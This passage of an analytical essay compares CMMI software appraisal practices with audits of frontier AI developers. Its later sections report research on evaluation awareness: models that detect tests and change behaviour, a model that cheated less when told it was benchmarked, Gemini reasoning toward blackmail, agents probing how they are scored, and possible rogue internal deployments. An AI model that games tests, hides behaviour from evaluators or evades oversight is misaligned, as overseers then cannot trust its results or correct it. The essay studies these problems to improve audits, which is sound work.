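Fast-growing suppliers changed sooner than that. Some Indian firms were adding up to 50 or 60 developers a week. At 50 a week, a firm takes on 5,200 people in two years, all of whom arrived after the appraisal. Some will have learned the process properly, but the old rating cannot show how many.

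Companies had good reasons to avoid a second appraisal, which cost money, disrupted work and could end in a lower level. Of the 878 organisations in the figures that Phillips presented, 86 had been appraised more than once. However, that version of the method was only about three years old, so many of the others may just not have had a second appraisal yet.

### Coverage rules and a three-year limit

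The Software Engineering Institute's *SCAMPI Version 1.2 Updates* (2006) limited the validity of appraisal results to at most three years. Results from the previous version of the method would lapse on 31 August 2007 or three years after the appraisal, whichever came later. Richter described this as the end of "level for life." The sponsors also changed the model, adding a goal about getting projects to use the organisation's processes and stressing that a project should have its process in place from the start.

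The SEI, and later the CMMI Institute, revised the rules on choosing projects several times.

| Version of the method | Which projects the team had to examine | What the company could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, from 2002 | "Typically" at least two examples of each process | Which projects, and largely how many |
| 1.2, from 2006 | Three examples of each project-level practice if the unit had more than three projects, with every important kind of project represented | Which projects |
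| 1.3, in use by 2011 | A minimum from each kind of project, set by a formula | Which projects of each kind, and how many kinds to declare |
| 2.0 and later, from 2019 | A random selection made by the CMMI Institute's computer system | Which projects are on the list, and whether to ask for another selection |

Campo (2012) explained in *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* that the designers of the version 1.2 rule had wanted one project examined in full and several others in part, so that the team would see a wide range of work. "All too often," companies instead offered three projects with evidence for everything, and the number of projects per appraisal peaked at three. Campo was an engineer at the defence contractor Raytheon and had helped write the next version of the model. Dalton remembers that SEI quality staff gave three as an answer when appraisers pressed them for an acceptable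 minimum.

Version 1.3 replaced the rule of three with a formula. The company first sorted its projects into groups that worked in different ways, for example because they were in different cities or served different customers. The minimum number of projects from each group was

(number of groups × projects in that group) ÷ total number of projects,

rounded to the nearest whole number and never less than one. Campo gave the example of a fictional company with 149 projects in five groups of 4, 49, 5, 16 and 75. For the largest group, 5 × 75 ÷ 149 is about 2.5, which rounds up to three. The five minimums are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3, so the team has to examine eight projects.

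Before rounding, these minimums always add up to the number of groups, so the sample size depends on how many ways of working the company declares and hardly at all on how many projects it has. A company with ten times as many projects in the same proportions would also need eight. If a company declares that all its projects work in the same way, it needs only one.

The formula didn't lead teams to examine more projects. Campo (2012), in *SCAMPI A V1.3 MDD Usage Profile*, compared about 1,280 published appraisals and found an average of 4.4 projects per appraisal under the version 1.2 rules and 4.2 under version 1.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the 850 appraisals under the new rules, 136 declared no differences between projects, and 11 left out a group the rules required. Teams did not examine more projects in larger units than in smaller ones.

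Campo concluded that small organisations can be as varied as large ones. That may be part of the explanation, but teams may also have kept to the number they were used to. Over the first year of data, the average number of declared differences fell from 1.45 to 1.19, and of projects from 4.8 to 3.9. Companies may have been dropping distinctions that did not matter, as Campo advised, or they may have noticed that fewer distinctions meant less work.

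Under all these rules, people still chose the individual projects. Campo advised considering how far along each project was, whether it had a customer review coming up and whether its work was classified. These factors are sensible, but a company could also use them to justify leaving out a bad project.

### Random samples and follow-up appraisals

Under the current rules, the lead appraiser sends the CMMI Institute a list of all the unit's projects, and the institute's system picks projects at random and assigns parts of the model to each. No project has to supply evidence for the whole model, so the company cannot rely on three showpiece projects. According to Dalton, every project in the unit has to be ready.

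The lead appraiser and the sponsor still have some choice over which projects are examined. The CMMI Institute lets the lead appraiser reject the first two selections. The third is final unless the lead appraiser opens a new appraisal record and restarts the timetable. The sponsor can ask for a particular project to be included, and the lead appraiser can add others from the list. The lead appraiser must request the selection between 35 and 60 days before the main phase of the appraisal, so the company has at least five weeks' notice.

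The option to reject a selection matters most when samples are small. In the example above, the firm passed 24% of the time with four random projects. If it knows which projects are weak, and its lead appraiser is willing to reject two selections because they are weak, its chance rises to about 56%. With 20 projects, its chance rises only from 0.08% to 0.24%. Lead appraisers can also have honest reasons to reject a selection, and nothing here shows how often they reject one for bad reasons.

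A random sample of projects is also only as representative as the list it is drawn from. In *Appraisal Project and Organizational Support Function Eligibility*, the CMMI Institute reported that it had rejected several appraisals because they included projects that had been closed or inactive for more than six months. It had also noticed lead appraisers submitting only closed projects, which the rules permit within the six-month limit. A closed project is easy to show an appraiser because its paperwork is complete and its staff have no deadline to meet, but it reveals less about how the unit works now.

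Ratings still last three years. Most companies then have a full new appraisal, but they can instead ask for a smaller "sustainment" appraisal, which extends the rating by up to two years. In Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *We need CMMI Level 3. What are the different types of appraisals* (2025), Dalton explained that to get the extension, a company must persuade the lead appraiser and ISACA, the institute's owner, that little has changed. Large growth, a change of management or a reorganisation can rule it out. A supplier hiring 50 developers a week would probably not qualify. Dalton mentioned no conditions that would end the original three-year rating early.

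The sustainment appraisal needs a team of only two. According to the CMMI Institute's *Sustainment Appraisals*, the institute's system selects about a third of the sample, including any weaknesses from the previous appraisal, and the lead appraiser examines that third in depth. The lead appraiser chooses the other two-thirds and examines them at a high level.

Under the CMMI Institute's sampling policy, projects for a sustainment appraisal are randomly selected only from those that the original appraisal covered. The Defense Department's complaint, however, was about new projects. Checking the old ones can show whether they have kept up their standards, but not whether the company uses its process on work that began later.

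### California appraises the project it was buying

A buyer can avoid most of these difficulties by having someone appraise the project it is paying for. Margo Visitacion, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly suggested to Koch that a customer should want everyone on its project to have gone through the assessment.

California's court administration went further in 2011. Deloitte Consulting had been building a single case management system for the state's trial courts since June 2007, and the system had grown to about six million lines of code. Around the beginning of 2010, as it was about to enter acceptance testing, serious quality problems emerged and delayed it by about a year. State law required an independent assessment, and the administration commissioned two, one of Deloitte's way of working and one of the software.

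The organisational unit in the first assessment was the project itself. Four outside appraisers spent 15 to 19 August on site in Santa Ana and compared the project with the requirements of level 3. Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) concluded that the project had not achieved that level. The team made 336 judgements about individual practices, and found 255 fully implemented, 27 largely implemented, 54 only partially implemented and none missing.

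On paper, the project met the requirement in the outsourcing vendors' argument, because it had worked from the start to a process based on CMMI and Deloitte's company-wide methods. But the appraisers found no evidence that staff had used Deloitte's central store of project measurements for either the original estimates or the revised plan. Managers had set thresholds for taking action but did not actively use them. For several years, nobody audited whether the project was following its risk management process. The appraisers called the management style reactive and more typical of level 2.

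This case shows that a large project can make little use of important parts of a company-wide process. An appraisal of a few other Deloitte projects might well have missed that. The case covers only one troubled project, so it isn't evidence of how Deloitte's other projects were doing.

The second contractor, K3 Solutions, reviewed samples of the documents and code, ran some tests and concluded that the system would perform as designed. Both findings went to the legislature with the Administrative Office of the Courts' *CCMS Independent Third Party Quality Assurance Reports* (2011). The one-page summary mentioned gaps against the CMMI benchmarks but not that the project had missed level 3.

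Appraising the project itself is possible only once the project exists. California got its result four years into the work, too late to help it choose a supplier. A buyer comparing bids could instead ask which managers and developers will do the work and whether an appraisal has covered them. It could also write an early appraisal of the project into the contract.

### Which AI systems an audit covers

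A frontier AI developer may be running many systems at once, comparable to the 200 projects. Brundage and colleagues list some of them: several saved versions of a model from different stages of training, research models that only staff use, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, copies in data centres that a customer controls, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved of these and missing a riskier one. The finding about the audited system may be correct, but it misleads when people treat it as a finding about the whole company.

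The CMMI Institute selects projects at random, but an AI auditor needs to choose the riskiest systems from a complete list, which takes judgement as well as access. Random selection suits a software customer, who wants to know what a typical project is like because its own will probably be typical. With AI, one dangerous system may cause most of the harm. If one of a developer's 200 systems is dangerous, a random sample of 20 has only a 10% chance of including it. As in software, the company being audited should not choose what is examined.

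Internal models are a particular concern because they may be more capable than anything the developer has released and have fewer safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) records companies' survey answers about how they manage these models. OpenAI answered that a model needs additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company releases it, if it reaches or is expected to reach "Critical" capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

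For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside evaluator METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without people knowing. An audit limited to public chatbots could not have established this about the agents used inside the companies.

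METR set an explicit assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so the report's conclusions are about the models the four companies had in that month. METR called the exercise a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends keeping such work up to date by having a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Each report would argue that this use is safe, and an auditor could check it as it came out. The developer would still decide what counts as "substantially" riskier, unless someone set a threshold in advance.

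### When an AI audit goes out of date

A software supplier had to hire people or take on new work before its rating became misleading, whereas an AI developer can change an audited system in an afternoon without altering the model. Users' experience also depends on the model's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, its tools, its memory and which of several models handles a given request. Switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can make misuse much easier. Brundage and colleagues call changes in these settings "configuration drift" and estimate that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

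The tested system can differ from the released one from the start. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside assessors of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking received early versions of the model as well as final launch candidates. Testing early versions gives a developer time to fix problems. But results from an early version apply to the released model only if someone checks that the differences do not matter.

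Businesses that build products on someone else's model have even less control. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) studies fairness audits, which test whether a system treats groups of people differently. It reviewed providers' contracts and found none that promised to keep a specific model stable or to give notice of changes to it. Every contract let the provider discontinue models, and no notice period was long enough to cover a year between audits. A business could pass an annual audit and be running on a different model for most of the following year.

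Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that a system is unlikely to help with a serious cyberattack, assuming that a certain filter is on and that the model cannot run code. That finding would lapse on the day the developer let the model run code, even if the audit was only a week old. A CMMI rating, by contrast, stays valid for three years however much the company changes in the meantime.

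For this to work, somebody has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues recommend different methods for things that change at different speeds:

- periodic in-depth reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how managers make decisions and whether staff feel free to raise problems
- a new review after an event such as a major release or a serious incident
- continuous automated monitoring of things that can change at any time, such as the system's settings and its behaviour towards customers.

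*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also treats a finding of robustness as valid only while the conditions behind it hold, and recommends reassessment in proportion to the size and risk of each change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that repairs are changes too. If a developer responds to an audit by restricting what an agent may do, or by having people review its work, it is making a new claim about how the system behaves, and that claim needs its own evidence.

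Event-triggered reviews depend heavily on the developer, which knows about a change before anyone else and may also decide whether it is big enough to report. The sustainment appraisal has the same weakness, but the company has to make its case to the body that owns the process model, and most AI audits have no equivalent body. An auditor can reduce the problem by agreeing a list of triggers beforehand and by periodically running the same tests through the service that customers use to see whether the answers have changed.

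Another approach is to audit a company's systems and governance, which change more slowly than its models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that these audits give broader and more durable coverage than audits of individual models, although model audits give the most direct view of dangerous abilities. The outsourcing vendors argued similarly that a shared process covers every project, and both arguments can fail when staff don't follow the process. For example, a developer may have a sound procedure for approving releases but skip it for an internal model that researchers need urgently. An auditor who relies on the procedure should check that staff followed it for several recent models, including internal ones, and should choose those models without the developer's help.

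### What auditors can do now

Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. An audit at that level focuses on one system and cannot support a conclusion about a whole company. But the auditor can, with very little effort, record exactly which version and settings were tested, on what dates and under what assumptions. METR's pilot has since shown that an outside evaluator can examine internal models at four leading developers within about a month, if the developers cooperate.

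Auditors can also monitor a public service automatically with ordinary customer access. This will detect some changes in behaviour, but usually not the reason for them. Monitoring internal settings requires the developer's agreement and a secure connection to its systems.

Auditors cannot yet confirm that a developer's list of models is complete. To do that, they would have to account independently for the developer's computing power, which only AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would do in depth. Until such audits are feasible, an auditor who picks the riskiest systems from the list relies on the developer to have listed them.

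## Evidence prepared for the assessor

Even an assessor who picks the projects depends on the company for evidence about them. Managers supply the documents and release staff for interviews, and they usually know weeks ahead what the assessors will look for. Some preparation is reasonable, since an appraisal would take far longer if nobody had collected the paperwork. Preparation becomes gaming when it changes what the evidence seems to show.

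### Cramming for known questions

Bidders could cram for the 1987 questionnaire because they had its yes-or-no questions in advance. Bollinger and McGowan (2009), in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, called the 85 questions about organisation and process an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a rating that could bar a company from federal contracts. Because the rating depended on so few answers, a company could change it by hurriedly introducing a handful of practices.

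Bollinger and McGowan were updating their 1991 article, which had argued that the grading system was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging software organisations. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* that the article had a serious flaw, and pointed to SEI instructions restricting what evaluators could base a contract award on. Such instructions help only if buyers follow them, and many defence programmes later simply asked bidders for a level. By 2009 Bollinger and McGowan had a milder view of CMMI, calling it a collection of reasonable practices that were necessary for important software but not sufficient.

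The on-site visits that followed the questionnaire did not end the problem. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell, 2000) lists several practices that distorted the results. Contractors gave deliberately vague or detailed answers, offered unsuitable sample projects and coached their staff. Both kinds of answer can hinder a team with only a few days on site, because a vague answer gives the team nothing to check and a very detailed one uses up the time it has for checking.

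### Coached staff and insiders on the team

Coaching undermines the interviews, which are the main check on the documents. David Constant, a lead appraiser and partner in the consultancy Process Inc., told Koch about a company whose managers had coached all the developers on what to say. Constant stopped the interviews and from then on named each interviewee just before the interview began.

Naming interviewees late could not undo coaching that everyone had already received, but it stopped managers from choosing who would speak and from briefing that person on the questions the last interviewee had faced. Constant thought the company was very good and would easily have reached its level without coaching, so coaching is weak evidence that a company is bad. It does make good and bad companies harder to tell apart, because the appraiser hears the same answers from both.

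The company's own employees on the appraisal team had a conflict of interest, because they had to report colleagues' failings while their employer wanted a particular level. One anonymous lead appraiser told Koch, "They have conflicting objectives." Insiders are useful because they know where to find things and can tell when an answer is implausible. But they also help decide whether a weakness is minor or serious, and a lenient decision on one practice can save the rating.

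### Documents written or borrowed for the appraisal

Staff can see from the organisation's list of documents for each practice which ones are missing. Under the current rules, they have at least five weeks' notice, which is long enough to write up a review that nobody held. The appraisal team can catch this by checking the file's creation date or by asking the people named in it what happened at the review.

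*Data Sufficiency*, a CMMI Institute notice to lead appraisers, reports several instances in which the evidence presented to a lead appraiser did not belong to the organisation under appraisal. The notice gives no names or dates and does not explain how the evidence came to be presented. It reminds appraisers that anything produced outside the organisational unit is inadmissible, and that they must be able to trace every document and statement to the unit's own projects or support functions.

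A lead appraiser who finds such evidence should investigate, and the appraisal may be cancelled. If the institute decides that someone knowingly accepted fraudulent evidence to help the company get its rating, it will reject the appraisal and may also withdraw the lead appraiser's certification.

The notice also warns that a lead appraiser who cannot read the company's language depends on an interpreter's skill and objectivity to tell whether a document is genuine. Most appraised units are now in China, so this could affect many appraisals led by foreigners.

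### Imitating the statistics of levels 4 and 5

Levels 4 and 5 are in one way the easiest to imitate, although they should be the hardest to fake because they require statistical control on top of everything in level 3. Any developer can tell an interviewer whether colleagues review one another's code, but judging whether a chart amounts to a valid statistical model takes training. An assessor without that training may accept any chart with the right title.

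At these levels, a firm sets numerical objectives, uses past data to establish how its processes normally perform (a baseline), and builds models that predict results. The CMMI Institute audits some appraisals, and its audit policy, *CMMI® Quality* (2025), lists problems that these audits typically find, including several imitations of the practices above.

| What a high-maturity firm should have | What audits found instead |
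|---|---|
| Objectives that staff can measure | Objectives that nobody could quantify or measure |
| A model that predicts results with their likely variation | A simple distribution table, or a formula with no allowance for chance |
| Predictions that depend on factors managers can control | Simple ratios that leave those factors out |
| Models that draw on the firm's own baselines | No link between the models and the baselines |
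| Control limits, calculated from how the process behaves | Specification limits, which state what someone wants |

The mix-up over limits shows how a practice can look right and do nothing. Suppose a firm takes 10 hours on average to repair a fault, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average, which here means 4 and 16 hours. A repair that takes 18 hours is outside them, and staff should find out what has changed. If the firm instead draws its line at 20 hours, the most its contract allows, the chart looks much the same, but the 18-hour repair falls below the line and staff aren't prompted to investigate it.

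The policy gives no counts, and some firms may have misunderstood the statistics. Appraisers were sometimes at fault too, since the list refers to tables and ratios "being accepted" as models. The list also includes staff who could not explain how they had put a process together to meet its objectives. Asking for that explanation is a good test, because a rehearsed employee can name a chart but will find it harder to describe a decision based on it.

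### AI developers and tests they already know

A frontier AI developer's test results can look better than its model's everyday behaviour because the developer tuned the model to tests it knew about or showed the assessor only its better results. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which has no counterpart in software appraisal. Coached employees changed their answers for the appraiser only because a manager had decided to coach them, whereas a model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending or knowing about it.

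Tuning to known tests is the closest match to cramming. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on questions like those in a published test, without making it any safer in general. Scores can also rise by accident when test answers get into the material a model learns from or can look up, which researchers call contamination. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes contamination in BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model taking the test could come across them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

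Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a test for dangerous abilities it leads assessors to overestimate the danger. But if a developer trains a model to refuse the particular harmful requests in a safety test, the model looks safer than it is.

AI agents may also try to find out about a test themselves. METR's August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident found that the agents wanted to understand how an evaluation scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

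### Results the developer selects

Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings. Assessors with private access often depend on the developer's own figures too. METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own, for which it had 10 business days of access. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

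The terms were tighter still in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

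Neither case is evidence that Anthropic hid anything. But a reviewer who sees only the company's report is unlikely to notice evidence the company left out, though they can judge whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence it includes.

A developer may also withhold results for a good reason and say so. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used exotic scenarios to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation of that kind.

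### How well models recognise a test

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, or test awareness. They can measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by examining its internal signals.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use. Nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task.

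Li and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model had the top score in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

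These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly. They also found that every judging model rated transcripts of real use as less test-like when Claude models had written them, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a much sharper contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They ran GPT-5.2 on a set of standard tests, then had a separate copy of the model classify the transcripts alongside real ChatGPT conversations. The copy classed 98.9–100% of the transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.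 If a model used the same judgement to decide when to behave well, it would behave well in nearly every test but in only about one in 20 real conversations.

Models can detect tests much more often than they mention their suspicions. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% of one group of alignment tests and 26.8% of another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Other models do so more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can compare the rate in their tests with the rate in live use to see whether the tests look artificial, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for the language model Beam. The report cautions that a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

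### Whether it changes what they do

Recognising a test matters to an auditor only if the model then behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the Safety Validity Gap:

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are a model's scores on the same safety measure in two situations that differ only in how much they look like a test. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests that look like a test and 70% of matching requests that look real, the gap is 20 percentage points. The formula gives only the size of the gap, so an auditor also needs to report which score was higher.

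In most of the evidence, models behave better when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models control of simulated robots and set them hazardous tasks. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single response and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the model may have suspected a test mainly when a task was so blatantly dangerous that it would have refused anyway. Suspicion also didn't always prevent unsafe behaviour. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in an evaluation, but it decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the pour.

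*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers more direct evidence of cause and effect. In an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. It cheated 7% of the time when peralice added one line at the top of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The comparison used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

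Anthropic's own figures also suggest a growing effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, readings of its internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little information on whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour in the system card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5.

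Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a made-up scenario. When it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking contest, it took more unethical actions, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers turned test awareness up or down inside several models, and the effect on safety varied in size and direction. An auditor therefore cannot correct a safety score by subtracting a standard allowance for test awareness.

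### Private tests and surprise requests

Humphrey hoped that making the questions public would encourage useful preparation. An AI auditor can encourage it by announcing what it will measure while keeping the actual questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, not just check the company's choices, and to protect those measures and criteria from gaming.

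Questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's computers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because a data retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. Private questions also do little to disguise a test. The set on which GPT-5.2 did so well included two of OpenAI's private tests.

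Another proposal is to keep information about tests and monitoring out of models' training data. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, argues that this is technically feasible and would make tests harder for models to game, but acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition. A model trained this way could still recognise an exam-style question.

Surprise works better on people than on models. An auditor can name interviewees at the last minute, as Constant did, or ask on the spot for the records of a particular release decision, so that staff have no time to rehearse or to write missing documents. Even without notice, a model can detect from the request itself whether it is being tested.

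### Making tests look like real use

Williams and colleagues tried to remove clues that the model was being tested. They took earlier ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these rates with the model's rates after release. On all three of their measures, test awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

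When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. They also underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2.

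Very rare failures are harder to catch by simulation. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Auditors will therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, even though models detect many such tests.

An outside auditor also lacks the developer's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Estimates from the public data are accurate enough for a rough check without the developer's help. For a more accurate check, the auditor would need access to the private conversations and a say in which ones to use.

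With white-box access, an auditor can instead try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add a certain kind of note to computer code only during tests. When they shifted its internal signals towards those of normal use, it added the notes less often. Few outside assessors have this kind of access, and a harmless habit that researchers planted is probably easier to suppress than one that nobody knows about.

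### Checking the results and the model

Re-running a sample of the developer's own tests is a good defence against selected results. Suppose a model's answers vary, and it has a 10% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. A developer that runs the test 10 times has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to show (1 − 0.9^10). If the auditor then runs the test once, the model has a 90% chance of failing. The auditor should choose which tests to repeat, for the same reason that an appraiser should choose which projects to examine.

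Repeating a test does not correct for test awareness, because a model that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again and give the same misleading result. The auditor may then take the second result as confirmation of the first.

The auditor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one people use, and checking the weights is not enough. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and gave outside evaluators different versions of the model, some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The card states which configuration each section's results come from.

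Safeguards can also change the answers during a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks it was given. It wrongly flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The handover appeared in a separate log, not in the response, so an evaluator who read only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators reported the affected tasks separately.

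In June 2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model's answers without telling the user, to avoid helping others develop frontier models. Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after strong criticism. If the policy had stayed, an outside evaluator testing whether the model could do AI research might have mistaken the effect of the hidden safeguard for the model's true ability. Auditors therefore need the logs that record which model and safeguards handled each request.

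### What staff can reveal

Employees know things that documents and tests may not show, such as how many times a team ran a test before reporting it, or whether someone trained the model on questions similar to those in the test. CMM appraisers interviewed staff in confidence for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to interview staff too. A confidential interview protects an employee less if managers arranged it and know who attended. It would be safer to let staff contact the auditor directly, without the company knowing, and to forbid the company to punish them for it.

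The auditor would still need to check what employees reported, since they may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But the auditor can use a tip to decide which test to repeat or which log to request. Employees are less help in finding out whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, because they may have seen it only in the same tests as the auditor.

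## Who chooses and pays the assessor

In software process appraisals, the company being appraised chose the lead appraiser and paid the fee. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators too. An assessor can examine the right projects, question staff without warning, find a serious weakness, and still report a false result because an honest one would lose them future work.

### Ratings for sale

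A lead appraiser, whom Koch calls by the pseudonym Jane Smith, described a meeting with an executive in about 1994. The executive's company needed level 2 to bid for Defense Department contracts, but Smith knew from earlier discussions that it was at level 1. "How much for a Level 2?" the executive asked. Smith left, but a second appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating.

Smith recalled the meeting ten years later and did not see what the other two agreed. The story is good evidence that someone tried to buy a rating and fair evidence that someone sold one, but it is little help in judging how common this was.

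An appraiser could also sell a rating without anyone offering a bribe. Frank Koch (not the journalist), a lead appraiser at the consultancy Process Strategies, said that some Chinese consulting companies promised their clients a certain level and then expected him to award it. "The term is called selling a rating," he said, and he refused to work for certain consultancies. An appraiser who went along could expect these companies to send more clients. Frank Koch competed with such appraisers, so he had a reason to complain about them, but he made the accusation under his own name.

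A company could use a lead appraiser from its own staff, whose salary and promotion depended on the employer that wanted the rating. Version 1.2 of the appraisal method, introduced in 2006, barred lead appraisers from rating their own organisation because the model's sponsors had decided that the results could not be trusted otherwise. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the ban covered only the leader, so the rest of the team could still be employees.

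### Preparing a client and then rating it

A consultancy that prepares a company for an appraisal tells it which practices to introduce, helps write the procedures and collects the evidence. If the same consultancy then leads the appraisal, it is grading its own work. To fail the client, it would have to admit that its preparation had failed, and it might lose the contract for the next round of improvements. It may also misjudge the work in good faith, since someone who spent a year designing a measurement programme may be slow to notice that nobody uses it.

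Using the same firm as consultant and appraiser has practical advantages. A consultant who knows the company can find evidence quickly and is harder to fool with a rehearsed interview. Hiring one firm also costs less than hiring two, which matters because most appraised units have no more than 50 staff.

As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the 2006 rule barred lead appraisers who belonged to the organisation sponsoring the appraisal, so it did not cover an outside consultancy, even one that had written most of the client's procedures. Companies still commission their own appraisals under the current edition of CMMI.

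Financial auditing has stricter rules on this point, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow them by keeping audits strictly separate from consulting. However, using separate firms for auditing and consulting is not enough if the consultancy picks the assessor. Frank Koch did not work for the Chinese consultancies, but they decided whether he got the business.

### When inflating a rating pays

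An assessor who cares only about money will inflate a rating when

B > p × P

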